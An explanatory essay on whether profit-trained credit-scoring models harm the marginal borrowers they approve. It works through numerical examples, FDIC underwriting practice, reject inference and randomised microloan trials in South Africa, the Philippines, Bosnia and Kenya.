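# Profit-seeking AI credit models: whether they harm the borrowers they approve, and whether lending standards need revision

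## How a credit model decides, and why the most profitable borrower may not be the safest

A credit model is a formula or computer program that a lender uses to predict how a loan applicant will behave. Most predict default, meaning failure to repay as agreed, which lenders usually record once a payment is a set number of days late. The lender uses the prediction to approve or refuse the loan, and often to set the interest rate. Banks, card issuers, car finance companies, online lenders and firms that lend a few dollars at a time through mobile phones all work this way.

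For most of the history of consumer credit, lenders judged applicants by hand. *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (Langenbucher, 2022) recounts that credit managers looked for "capital, capacity, and character", and that until the 1960s lenders considered character the foundation of creditworthiness. Statistical formulas then replaced much of that judgement. They were quick and cheap because they used a short list of standard facts, and the market for consumer credit grew enormously. The formulas predicted default because a lender who avoids defaulters will generally make money.

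A lender can train a model on the money that past loans earned, then rank new applicants by expected profit rather than by their risk of default. Some applicants who seem likely to default still rank well, because they pay enough in interest and fees to cover the risk or because the lender loses little when they fail to repay. Older systems would have turned many of them away. The lender's profit doesn't show whether approval leaves these borrowers better or worse off, and supervisors wrote many of their standards when lenders mostly used simple formulas to predict default.

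### From application to decision

A loan applicant states an income, a job and an address, and the lender buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's repayment records. The lender then enters these facts into a scorecard, a simple statistical formula that gives points for a few borrower characteristics and adds them into a score that ranks applicants by default risk. *Scoring and Modeling* (2007) describes how developers build scorecards. It is a chapter of the credit card lending manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the United States agency that insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, wrote for its examiners. A developer takes a sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 refused applicants, and looks for characteristics that separate good from bad. These typically include past repayment, current debts,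 time at the present address and time with the present employer. The manual is old, but in *Credit Card Lending*, a later module, the agency still directs examiners to it as their primary reference.

A credit score only ranks applicants. To estimate a borrower's probability of default, the chance that they will default within a set period, the lender checks what share of past borrowers with that score defaulted. It then needs a cut-off, the score or probability at which it switches from approving applicants to refusing them. According to the FDIC, managers choose the cut-off by comparing the revenue they would gain from approving more people with the cost of the extra bad loans. Profit has therefore always played a part in lending decisions, but it affected only where managers set the cut-off for everyone, and default risk alone determined which applicants met it.

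Lenders also set underwriting rules around the cut-off, which are fixed conditions for approval such as a minimum score or a maximum ratio of debt to income. In *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), another chapter of the same manual, the FDIC describes systems that approve everyone in one range of scores and decline everyone in another, subject to additional rules. For example, a bankruptcy on file may count against an applicant whatever the score. Staff review some of the cases in between, and they can override the system to approve or decline an applicant. Finally, the lender sets the price. Under risk-based pricing, it charges more to applicants it considers more likely to default.

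In lending, machine learning usually replaces a statistical scorecard surrounded by fixed rules. FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, notes in *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) that lenders have relied on automated systems for decades, and that the traditional ones use linear or logistic regression, which weights each variable by how well it predicts the outcome. Popular accounts are therefore misleading when they contrast the new models with "rules", as they often do.

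### What machine learning changes, and what the lender still chooses

A machine-learning model learns complex patterns from many variables, sometimes thousands, instead of using a formula specified in advance. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on small loans that the online lender Monedo made in Spain, with 2,409 characteristics for each application. The model can also learn how variables interact. A simple scorecard deducts the same points from everyone with a new job, whereas a machine-learning model may treat a new job as a bad sign in someone with heavy card debts and as harmless in someone with savings. Because the model distinguishes borrowers more finely, the lender can set prices person by person.

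The gain in accuracy from machine learning varies. Among the studies FinRegLab collected, one on American mortgages found that a machine-learning model beat two kinds of logistic regression by 1.4% and 0.8% on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Another, on commercial loans in Greece, found gains of 9% and 18% for two machine-learning methods. Other lenders may not see gains as large as those in the Greek study.

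The lender chooses what the model predicts. Default scoring ranks applicants by probability of default, and profit scoring ranks them by the money the lender expects to make from them. Either target can be used with any technique, so a lender can fit a plain regression to profit or a machine-learning model to default. The FDIC already described "revenue scoring" in 2007, which ranked new card accounts by the revenue they were expected to bring in over twelve months, using signs such as how much of the balance a customer carried over from month to month. A cardholder who clears the balance every month is among the safest borrowers but pays no interest.

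Wang and Ni (2020), in *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending*, compared the two kinds of target on about 1.12 million loans from LendingClub, an American website where investors funded loans to individuals. Borrowers failed to repay 19.56% of the loans. In one of their examples, a borrower who repays in full still earns the investor less than expected. The borrower takes out $6,000 at 14.99% for three years, which would yield about $2,700 in simple interest, but clears the debt after sixteen months, having paid about $1,000 in interest. The gap per year of lending is much smaller, roughly 12% against 13%, because the investor gets the money back early and can lend it again. Wang and Ni also found that some loans that ended in default earned the investor more than some loans that were repaid in full.

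### Two applicants

The lender's side of the matter fits in one line:

expected profit = (1 − p) × interest − p × loss on default − cost

Here p is the probability of default. Interest is what the lender earns if the borrower repays. Loss on default is the part of the loan the lender never gets back, after counting payments made before the default and anything it collects afterwards. Cost is what the lender spends on funding and handling the loan, whether or not the borrower repays.

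Take a one-year loan of $1,000 that costs $50 to fund and handle, and two invented applicants.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 5% | 30% |
| Interest if the borrower repays | $150 | $360 |
| Loss on default | $600 | $400 |
| Interest × chance of repayment | $142.50 | $252 |
| Loss × chance of default | $30 | $120 |
| Cost | $50 | $50 |
| **Expected profit** | **$62.50** | **$82** |

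A lender that only approves applicants with a probability of default below 10% accepts A and refuses B. A lender that ranks applicants by profit puts B first, even though B is six times as likely to default.

How risky could B become before the loan stopped paying? Setting expected profit to zero and solving for p gives

break-even p = (interest − cost) ÷ (interest + loss on default)

The break-even probability of default is 310 ÷ 760, or about 41%, for B and 100 ÷ 750, or about 13%, for A. A 10% cut-off is therefore sensible for loans on A's terms but has no particular justification for loans on B's. The right cut-off depends on the loan's price, so a single cut-off stops making commercial sense when prices vary between borrowers.

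If the lender gave B the same terms as A, it would expect to lose $125. Raising the interest from $150 to $360 turns that into a profit of $22, and cutting the loss on default from $600 to $400 adds another $60. The higher interest therefore accounts for most of the improvement. A riskier borrower can cost the lender less per default because larger instalments bring in more money before a default, and some lenders have first claim on a car or a bank account. The FDIC noted in 2007 that subprime loans, which go to people with a much higher risk of default, can be profitable if the price covers the higher losses and the overheads.

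The example holds p fixed as the price rises, which makes the expensive loan look better than it is. FinRegLab reports that critics of risk-based pricing argue that higher charges themselves cause some defaults because people cannot keep up the payments. If the more expensive loan raised B's probability of default from 30% to 40%, the lender would still make $6.

### The borrower's side of the same loan

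Suppose two people, B1 and B2, fit B's description. Their applications are identical, so any model gives them the same probability of default and the same expected profit of $82. If the loan works out, each gains $200 after interest, perhaps because it paid for a car repair that saved a job. If they default, B1 loses a tenancy and pays court costs, $1,000 in all, while B2, who has family to fall back on, loses $300.

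The loan is worth 0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $1,000 = −$160 to B1 and 0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $300 = +$50 to B2. These figures are treatment effects, the difference the loan makes to each borrower compared with not getting it. The lender's records contain payments and arrears but not the $1,000 or $300 losses that determine whether the loan does harm, so a better prediction of default or profit would not help the lender tell the two borrowers apart.

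Borrowers also have a break-even default probability, which is the gain from a repaid loan divided by the sum of that gain and the cost of default. B2's is 40%, almost the same as the lender's 41%, so a lender protecting its own money would also roughly protect B2, without intending to. B1's is only about 17%. When B1's probability of default is between 17% and 41%, the lender wants to make a loan that B1 would be better off without.

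In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues model the bank's return and the borrower's change in credit score as separate functions of the borrower's repayment probability. Each has a gain if the borrower repays and a loss if the borrower defaults. They prove that a bank that simply maximises profit never lowers a group's average credit score, under an assumption they call mild. The assumption is roughly that the loss from a default, relative to the gain from a repaid loan, is larger for the bank than for the borrower.

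On A's terms, a default costs the lender $650, including the $50 of expenses, while repayment earns it $100, a ratio of 6.5. B1's own ratio of loss from default to gain from repayment is 5. Even B1 would be safe on A's terms, because the lender would stop lending at a 13% chance of default, before B1 started to lose on average at 17%. On B's terms, the lender's ratio falls to about 1.5, and B1 loses this protection because of the higher price and better recovery that made B profitable.

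Much then depends on how bad default is for the borrower, and researchers have mostly assumed an answer. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) measures harm by the credit score. A repaid loan raises the score, a default lowers it and a refusal leaves it unchanged, so approval can hurt somebody unlikely to repay more than refusal would. But a credit score is a narrow measure of harm, and it leaves out B1's tenancy. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) instead assigns points to the applicant: +10 for a loan that is repaid, −5 for one that ends in default, −1 for a refusal when the applicant would have repaid, and 0 for a refusal when the applicant would not have. With those weights, approval is better for anyone whose probability of default is below about 69%. On B1's figures the limit is 17%. The weights are illustrative,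 and the paper recommends that stakeholders and experts settle them together, but the gap between 17% and 69% shows how little one can conclude about harm from default rates alone.

A lender could try to measure how a loan affects the borrower's well-being. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) describes a second score that predicts this effect, which the lender adds to the profit score with a weight it chooses. The researchers trained it on data from 1,618 Nigerian customers. The lender had approved some of them at random, which made it possible to compare similar people with and without a loan. The researchers estimated that the most profitable policy slightly lowered average well-being, and that giving up 0.1% of profit would have raised it by 11%. They followed customers for only three months, in one market, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

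### Two ways to approve more people

A lender that announces a higher approval rate may have done either of two quite different things.

The model may have found safe people whom credit scores misjudge. Langenbucher uses the term "invisible prime" for applicants who have low scores but are good risks, and whom lenders used to ignore because finding them cost too much. There seem to be many of them. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares the credit industry's risk bands with those a machine-learning model would assign to the same people. Borrowers in the subprime band defaulted 44% of the time on average. Those the model would have moved up to "near prime" defaulted 17% of the time, and those it left in subprime 48%. FinRegLab also notes that about 20% of American adults have too little on file for the most widely used models to score them. Approving a person whose true risk is 17% rather than 44%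 is usually good for both sides, and ordinary default scoring is enough to identify such people. Even so, a borrower with as much at stake as B1 would only about break even at 17%.

Alternatively, the lender may have found risky borrowers, like applicant B, who pay enough before or after they default to make the loan profitable. The lender now accepts B's 30% chance of default because it has raised the price, improved its collections or switched its model's target from default to profit, not because it has found B to be safer than the old score suggested. It can collect money before the default through interest and fees, and afterwards through repossession, deductions from wages or a debt collector.

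The approval rate doesn't show whether a lender has found people it had misjudged or applicants like B, but default rates among the newly approved borrowers do, at least roughly. If those borrowers default about as often as existing customers, the lender had probably misjudged them. If they default much more often while profits hold up, they are like B. A model trained on profit will select both kinds of borrower and rank them together. It also may not approve more people at all. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Profits and Social Impacts* that profit-based targeting at lenders in three countries would have shut out more women and poorer households.

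### What lenders do not know about the people they refuse

All of these calculations need a value for p, and for people like B the lender often has no good one, because it observes repayment only for the people it approved. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. Nobody knows how the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) re-examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants. Of those accepted, 169 defaulted, but this default rate of about 4% does not cover the applicants the bank rejected.

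The direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see what happens. Banks rarely do this. The FDIC considered it too expensive, and possibly harmful, to lend to people a bank would otherwise refuse just to improve a model. Developers instead use "reject inference", which means guessing the likely outcomes for refused applicants based on similar applicants who got loans.

Monedo did run the experiment, approving 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning they had at least three consecutive months of arrears, compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the normal way. A lender that estimated the risk of all applicants from its own customers would have been far too optimistic. Kozodoi and colleagues also trained a model on data that labelled every refused applicant as a defaulter, and it was the least accurate of the ten approaches they compared. Their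 own method of inferring the missing outcomes was the most accurate, but it raised the chance that the model would rank a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one only from about 80% to 82%.

Statistical methods cannot solve this problem without an added assumption. One technique relies on a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the lender's decision. Bücker searched the German data and a second, much larger dataset and found none, because any competent lender's model will already have used a characteristic that predicts repayment. The remaining option is to estimate how large the error could be. Mansouri assumes a limit on how far refused applicants can differ from approved ones who look the same on paper, and derives the range of outcomes that fits it. Suppose that approved people with B's characteristics default 30% of the time, and that the odds of default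 for refused people with those characteristics are between half and double the odds for approved people. The refused people's probability of default could then be anything from 18% to 46%. At 18% the lender makes about $176 a loan, and at 46% it loses about $41.

So a profit model that recommends lending to people like B is often extrapolating from customers who passed an older, stricter test. If those loans lose money, the lender will soon find out. Harm to borrowers is harder to discover, because the lender has no record of it even for the people it approves.

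### Harm from approval and harm from refusal

When loans are cheap and a default costs the lender a lot, the lender's caution also protects borrowers. High prices and effective collection weaken that protection, and a model that selects for profit will favor the applicants for whom it is weakest, even if nobody at the lender intends this. The usual tests of a model compare its predictions with what happened. A model that approved thousands of people like B1 could pass them all, because B1 defaults as often as predicted and earns the lender what it expected. Langenbucher observes that the same search for informative signals can serve anything from fairly priced credit to predatory lending. Some jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom and the European Union, address this by requiring an affordability assessment, which checks whether the borrower can repay from income without hardship, as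 distinct from whether the lender will be paid.

Refusal can harm people too. A lender that turns away everyone who looks like B also turns away B2, who loses an expected $50 from each refusal. If more than about three quarters of such applicants are like B2, refusing all of them does more harm than approving all of them. The people refused still have the broken car, and some will borrow elsewhere on worse terms, so for them the fair comparison is with the worse loan. According to FinRegLab, defenders of risk-based pricing argue that it gave lenders the confidence to serve people they would otherwise have rejected. *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), by Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, reports an experiment in Nigeria in which a lender approved randomly chosen applicants it would normally have denied for small, expensive loans by phone. Three months later, those applicants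 reported substantially higher well-being than the ones who had gone without.

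## Randomised loan approvals in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia

Random approval measures a loan's effect much better than comparing borrowers with the people a lender refused, because the lender had reasons for refusing them. When a lender chooses at random between similar applicants, the average difference between the approved and refused groups a year later is the loan's average effect, apart from chance variation. Some borrowers, like B1, can still lose while others gain, and the average doesn't show this.

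Between 2004 and 2009, three lenders randomised loan approvals for marginal borrowers. None of them used a model trained on profit, but they kept the repayment records that such a model needs, and survey firms later interviewed people who had been given the chance of a loan and others who had not. In July 2026 Athey and colleagues used the repayment records to work out whom a profit-trained model would have picked. This is probably the closest anyone has come to directly testing how such a model affects borrowers.

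| | South Africa | Philippines | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2004 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2009 |
| Borrowers | Low-paid employees | Owners of very small businesses | Poorer people, most with some income from self-employment |
| Typical loan | $127 over 4 months | $220 over 13 weeks | About $1,000 over 57 weeks |
| Yearly cost | 200% APR | Over 60% | 22% APR |
| Marginal applicants in the trial | 787 | 1,601 | 1,196 |
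| Picked at random for approval or reconsideration | 325 | 1,272 | About 630 |
| Follow-up survey | 6–12 months later | 11–22 months later | 14 months later |

### South Africa: four-month loans at 200% APR

Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, economists at Yale and Dartmouth, ran the South African trial with one of the country's largest and most profitable micro-lenders. The lender's customers had jobs but little money, and it didn't ask what the loans were for. *Small individual loans and mental health* (Fernald, Hamad and colleagues, 2008) reports that the standard first loan cost 11.75% a month, charged on the original balance even as the borrower paid it down. On the median loan of $127, interest came to about $60. The borrower repaid the loan in four monthly instalments of about $47, each roughly 15% of a typical customer's monthly income.

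By the break-even formula, the lender would have covered its losses at that price until about 32% of borrowers defaulted, even if defaulters repaid nothing. This leaves out the cost of funding and handling the loan. In fact, 15–20% of its customers defaulted, yet the lender refused half of its new applicants.

For the experiment, loan officers sorted the people they had refused, ruling out 705 for suspected fraud, heavy debts or a very poor credit history and classing the other 787 as marginal. Software then randomly picked 325 of the 787 for a "second look", which encouraged the branch to reconsider them. Branch managers, whose pay depended partly on how their loans performed, still made the final decision. They approved 53% of the people picked, while 2% of the other marginal applicants also got a loan.

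The researchers compared everyone picked with everyone not picked, whether or not they got a loan (an intention-to-treat comparison). This keeps the two groups alike even though the managers' choices were far from random, but it dilutes the measured effect. If the whole difference came from the extra 51% who borrowed, the effect on those borrowers was about twice the average effect on everyone picked.

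According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*, a summary by the research non-profit that carried out the fieldwork, people picked for a second look were more likely to have kept their jobs six to twelve months later, had higher incomes, ate better and had more control over household decisions. These benefits seem to have come through employment. J-PAL's *Microcredit* (2018), a review of the evidence by a research network specialising in randomised trials, explains that borrowers kept their jobs because the money helped them absorb shocks that would have stopped them getting to work. The car repair in the example of B1 and B2 is a similar case.

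The results on mental health were less favourable. Fernald and colleagues found that 15.3% of the people picked for a second look had high stress without high symptoms of depression, against 6.0% of the others. This finding is fragile because a programming error dropped the mental-health questions from half the interviews, leaving 237 people, and because it was the only one of six comparisons of symptoms with a difference not easily explained by chance. Men picked for a second look had fewer symptoms of depression, but women did not. Fernald and colleagues suggest that taking on new economic activity may be stressful even when it goes well, though they had no data on how people used the loans.

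The lender also made a profit on its loans to marginal applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, though a much smaller one than on its loans to ordinary customers. Its old rules had therefore turned away people who would have been profitable to lend to and who, on average, did better with the loan. These loans charged 200% APR, so a high interest rate alone doesn't show that a loan harms the borrower.

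### The Philippines: business loans that did not grow businesses

The second trial tested a lender's scorecard directly. Karlan and Zinman, in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011), worked with First Macro Bank, a for-profit bank on the outskirts of Manila that lent to small businesses such as market traders and corner shops. The bank charged 2.5% interest a month on the declining balance, and up-front fees brought the yearly cost above 60%.

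The bank and the researchers built a scorecard from 0 to 100. The software refused applicants who scored below 31 and approved those above 59. It approved the rest at random, with a 60% chance for scores of 31 to 45 and an 85% chance for scores of 46 to 59. About three quarters of applicants fell into this middle band, so "marginal" here describes typical applicants more than a small group near a cut-off. Loan officers did not know that some decisions were random, but one found the underlying files and altered the assignments, so the researchers dropped that branch.

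Of the 1,272 people whom the software assigned to approval, 921 got a loan. A year or more later, people assigned to approval were 9.4 percentage points more likely than the others to have borrowed from a formal lender in the previous month, so the bank had met demand that other lenders were not meeting. But their households ran 7% fewer businesses and had 31% fewer paid employees. Their score on an index of well-being was a twentieth of a standard deviation lower, a tiny difference that was only just distinguishable from chance. Men reported more stress at work.

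It is unclear whether this harmed borrowers. Closing a weak sideline can be sensible, and Karlan and Zinman found the data on business profits too noisy to show whether owners ended up richer. They did find that borrowers were better able to cope with emergencies. The share who said they could raise 10,000 pesos from family or friends rose by about 10 percentage points from 37%. Borrowers also held less insurance, which suggests that they used credit instead.

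As for the bank, borrowers paid a third of the loans late at some point, and it wrote off 7.4%.

### Bosnia: a lender that lost money on the people it approved

*The Impacts of Microcredit* (Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues, 2012) reports the third trial. The lender was a microfinance institution, which makes small loans to people banks tend to refuse, and it did not use computer scoring. The researchers trained its loan officers to identify applicants they would normally reject but might accept if they took slightly more risk, and the officers got a small fee for each such loan. The researchers then randomly selected which of these applicants to offer loans, and nearly all of those selected accepted.

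The loans were meant for business and cost 22% APR. The share of households with income from self-employment rose by 6 percentage points, and the share earning wages fell by 8. Total household income did not change. Borrowers' households spent about 15% less per person each year than those of people who had been refused, and had 36% less in savings.

Augsburg and colleagues think the loans were too small for what people wanted to buy, so households made up the difference by spending less and drawing on savings. If so, those households might benefit later. Or they may have cut spending to meet repayments. When the researchers excluded households with payment difficulties, the drop in spending hardly changed, but they call this check far from conclusive. The individual results on spending and savings are also no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes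 tested, although together they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Young people aged 16 to 19 worked more hours in the family business, and there was weak evidence that fewer stayed in school. Neither a credit score nor the borrower's income would reflect such harms. Borrowers reported no more stress than people who were refused loans, even though many borrowers failed to repay.

The lender lost money on the marginal loans, with a return of −11.1%, while it made about 13% on loans to its regular customers. It wrote off 26% of the marginal loans and 9% of the regular ones made in the same months, which fell in the middle of the financial crisis. A loan at this price yields interest of about 13% of the sum lent, so if defaulters repaid nothing, the lender would break even at a default rate of about 12%, which is above the rate for regular customers and far below the rate for marginal ones.

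Across the three trials, the cheapest loans did worst for the lender and the most expensive did best for borrowers, at least in the short run. The trials also differed in country, customers and economic climate, so price may not be the reason. In Bosnia, part of the lender's loss was money that borrowers kept. Borrowers can therefore default at a high rate without being worse off, as long as the consequences of default are mild.

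### What a profit-trained model would have done

Athey and colleagues trained flexible machine-learning models to predict how profitable a loan to each applicant would be. They trained the models on what the lender knew about applicants at the time, such as income, education and sex, and on the repayment records of the loans it made. They then estimated the average profit margin of a hypothetical lender that ranked all the marginal applicants by predicted profit and lent only to the top third.

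In South Africa the margin would have been 7.4 percentage points higher, and in the Philippines 8.6 points higher. In Bosnia the models could not reliably identify the profitable applicants, and the original trial suggests why. Augsburg and colleagues found that age, sex, marital status and economic circumstances did not explain why marginal borrowers defaulted so much more than regular ones. Loan officers' impressions were more useful, since applicants they judged competent and trustworthy defaulted less, but a model can use those impressions only if someone records them.

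The profitable applicants, those in the top third, were less often women than the rest, had more education and came from better-off households. A lender that followed the model would have moved credit away from the groups that find it hardest to borrow.

Athey and colleagues then asked how much of the extra profit depended on this shift. They split applicants into five equal bands by household income before the loan and had the imaginary lender approve the most profitable third of each band, so the model could choose only among people with broadly similar incomes.

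| Gain in profit margin, in percentage points | Most profitable third overall | Most profitable third in each income band |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Philippines | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| All three trials pooled | 4.8 | 2.5 |

About half of the gain survives in the pooled figures, so roughly half of the model's advantage came from favouring richer applicants over poorer ones, and the other half from telling good and bad risks apart among people with similar incomes. This is fairly encouraging for a lender with a social mission, which could keep its poorer customers and still earn more than by choosing at random. But the rule costs real money, and a lender interested only in profit would have no reason to adopt it. The rule also protects people only on the basis of income. Women would benefit only to the extent that they are spread across the income bands in the same way as the applicants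 the model prefers.

### Does this answer the worry about risky borrowers?

In these trials the profitable borrowers were the better-off ones, whom any cautious lender would probably favour. The South African branch managers also favoured better-off applicants when they used their own discretion. Fernald and colleagues found that, among the people picked for a second look, those who received loans had higher incomes and more education than those who did not. On this evidence, the main danger from profit scoring is that lenders using it will refuse people who need credit, rather than that they will seek out applicants like B.

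These trials can't show whether that conclusion holds when a lender also sets the price for each borrower. Applicant B became profitable because the lender charged more and recovered more after a default, but in the trials the price hardly varied between customers, and 98% of the South African borrowers had the same standard contract. When everyone pays the same rate, profit depends mostly on the chance of default, the size of the loan and the amount recovered, so a profit model will tend to choose much the same people as a default model would.

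Letting the price vary can instead bring in people whom selection at a fixed price leaves out. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2020) uses data from a microfinance lender that had offered randomly chosen interest rates to repeat customers. A model that set each customer's rate to maximise revenue led more women and low-income people to take loans than the best single rate did. Fewer better-off people took loans, because the model raised their rates. But the poorer customers gained access because the model gave them lower rates, whereas B gets a loan by paying more than A.

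Whether the model expands or restricts credit also depends on the lending rules it replaces. In South Africa and Bosnia, the lender would normally have refused every applicant in the trial, so approving the top third would still have expanded credit. Athey and colleagues found that this expansion would reach fewer women and fewer of the poorer households than approving marginal applicants without regard to profit. In the Philippines, where three quarters of applicants counted as marginal, lending only to the top third would have cut off many people who could otherwise have expected a loan.

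### Why benefit is harder to predict than profit

The last part of the analysis looked at whether borrowers chosen for profit would have gained from the loan. Here Athey and colleagues used a method known as the R-learner, which estimates how a treatment effect varies from person to person. In rough form it rests on one relationship:

actual income − expected income ≈ (approved or not − chance of approval) × effect of the loan

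Expected income is what a model predicts from the applicant's characteristics, ignoring the loan. "Approved or not" is 1 or 0. The chance of approval is known from the experiment. For example, a Philippine applicant with a score of 50 had an 85% chance, so the bracket is 0.15 if the software approved them and −0.85 if it refused them. The method finds the pattern of effects, by type of applicant, that best fits the differences between actual and expected income across the whole sample. If approved applicants of some type tend to earn more than expected and refused ones less, the method estimates that the loan has a positive effect on people of that type.

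The estimates suggested that lending to the most profitable applicants would have raised borrowers' incomes by 18% in South Africa and 47% in the Philippines, with standard errors of 31 and 37 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals run from a loss of 43% to a gain of 79% in South Africa, and from a loss of 26% to a gain of 120% in the Philippines. These intervals are too wide to show whether profitable borrowers benefit. An effect would have had to exceed about 60% of income in South Africa and 70% in the Philippines to be distinguishable from chance. Effects that large are hard to imagine from the typical loan in either trial, which was worth about 3% of a year's income.

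J-PAL's review of seven microcredit trials, including the Philippine and Bosnian ones, gives another reason to doubt the large positive figures. None of the trials found a significant increase in average household income, and the review found no widespread harm. If the average effect is close to zero, a 47% gain for one group would mean either that others did much worse or that the estimate is mostly noise, and noise seems more likely.

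The models predicted profit usefully in two of the three countries and benefit to borrowers in none. Much of the gap arises because profit is easier to measure. A lender's accounts record the profit on every loan, and the amount can't exceed the interest and fees or fall much below the loss of the whole loan. A lender can estimate the benefit to borrowers only by comparing groups of people, whose incomes vary for many reasons unrelated to the loan. To do this, it has to refuse some applicants at random, find them again a year later and persuade them to answer questions.

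Better data may narrow the gap. *Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) reports an experiment in Egypt in which larger loans had small effects on average. A machine-learning model using psychometric data, from tests of personality and attitudes, separated business owners whose profits rose substantially from those whose profits fell. The Nigerian lender's well-being score is a similar attempt. Both depended on an experiment and on extra information that a lender doesn't need if it only cares about repayment. Athey and colleagues expect lenders to improve at predicting profit faster than at predicting benefit, and suggest that regulators or socially minded investors may have to enforce social goals. Given lenders' incentives, that seems right to me, since they collect data on profit simply by lending.

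### How far the results apply

Only about 180 marginal applicants in South Africa received loans, which is very few for training a model, and the 7.4-point gain may well look different in a larger group. In the Philippines, the comparison group of refused applicants had only 329 people, and the survey firm reached only 70% of the whole sample. In Bosnia, the share of people lost from the survey was about 10 percentage points higher among refused applicants than among approved ones, though the two groups still looked alike on the characteristics measured beforehand.

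All three trials involved small loans with little security, made in middle-income countries more than fifteen years ago. Mortgages and car loans are far larger relative to the borrower's income, and a borrower who defaults can lose their home or their means of getting to work. Unlike some of its competitors, the South African lender did not take repayments directly from wages. Where collection is tougher, default may harm borrowers more than it did in these trials, and lenders may also earn more from people who default.

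Trials of this kind measure effects only on marginal borrowers, not on people whom every lender would approve or on the 705 South Africans whom loan officers excluded from the start. A model that approved many people like those 705 would be lending without experimental evidence of how the loans affect them. The Nigerian phone-loan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues leaves a similar gap, as do studies of British payday loans that compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off.

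Finally, a single loan may not show the longer-term effects on the lender or the borrower. In Bosnia, 24% of the marginal borrowers took at least one more loan from the lender, compared with 16% of regular first-time customers. Profits from the marginal borrowers who repaid may eventually have covered the losses on the rest. If so, a model trained on the profit from first loans would have rejected people who were worth lending to. Augsburg and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because their follow-up was too short.

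## Loans scored from mobile-phone data in Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria

In Bosnia the lender may have needed to make a second or third loan to earn back what it lost on the first. Mobile-phone lenders in Africa plan for this from the start. They lend a new customer a dollar or two for a few weeks, expect many not to repay, and make their money on larger loans to those who do.

Few of these customers had ever borrowed from a bank. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 survey in which 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan, while fewer than 5% had one from a microfinance institution. A scorecard built on past repayment would have had no data on most of these customers, so a traditional lender would have turned them away.

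### How phone records replace a credit history

M-Shwari, which the telephone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched in Kenya in 2012, is the best-documented example. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) describes how it works. A customer must have used M-PESA, Safaricom's service for sending money by phone, for at least six months. The bank then computes a score from data such as how much airtime the customer buys, how often they borrow airtime, how many days their airtime balance falls below two shillings (two US cents), and how many people and firms they pay. Customers never see the score, only a credit limit, which may be as low as 100 shillings (about one dollar).

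Other lenders use different records. A scoring firm in Malawi used only mobile money transactions, while the Nigerian lender in the study by Björkegren and colleagues uses data its app can collect on how people use their smartphones. Scoring techniques also vary, and M-Shwari's may be a fairly conventional formula applied to unconventional data.

The score only has to be good enough for making a first loan, because the lender learns much more from whether the borrower repays it. Suppose the lender lends $3 for a month at 15% monthly interest to each of 100 strangers, and 30 never repay. It loses $90 and earns $31.50 in interest. It then lends $15 on the same terms to each of the 70 who repaid, and four of them default. It loses $60 and earns $148.50, so after two months it is $30 ahead, before running costs.

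The lender can find the 70 borrowers who repay only by also lending to the 30 who default. Its loss on those 30 is small and known in advance. The harm to the defaulters depends on what the lender does next, and in large part on whether it reports them to a credit bureau.

Because the loans are tiny, approving applicants at random is also cheap, and the Nigerian lender routinely runs randomised trials. This is partly why researchers know more about the effects of these loans than about the effects of most credit in rich countries.

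| | Kenya (M-Shwari) | Malawi (Kutchova) | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 7.5% for 30 days | 10% for 15 days, plus late fees | 15–22% a month |
| Typical first loan | From $1 | $1.40 | $3–$36, set at random |
| Comparison | People just above and below a cut-off | People just above and below a cut-off | Random approval |
| People surveyed | 4,136 | About 4,000 | 1,618 |
| Time from access to survey | 18 months or more | About 8 months for most | About 3 months |
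| Default | About 7% of first loans | 11% of loans never repaid, 4% repaid in part | 7% of loans; 23% of borrowers at least once |

### Kenya: fewer cutbacks after a bad event

Bharadwaj and colleagues had no random approvals to study, so they compared customers just above and just below the bank's credit-score cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups are much alike, except that the bank offers a loan straight away to those above the cut-off. Any sudden jump in outcomes at that point is therefore probably due to the loan. The researchers drew 6,000 customers from within ten points of the cut-off and reached 69% of them by phone.

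Customers above the cut-off were 24 percentage points more likely to have borrowed from M-Shwari than those just below it. Among those just below, 30% had also borrowed, because customers could earn a credit limit later by saving. The new loans added to other borrowing rather than replacing it.

Nearly 90% of households had suffered a bad event in the previous six months, such as an illness, a lost job or a failed harvest. Of those just below the cut-off, 68% had cut spending on something as a result, and access to loans lowered this share by 6.3 percentage points. Households with access to loans were also more likely to spend money on education, though that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Savings, assets and total consumption did not change.

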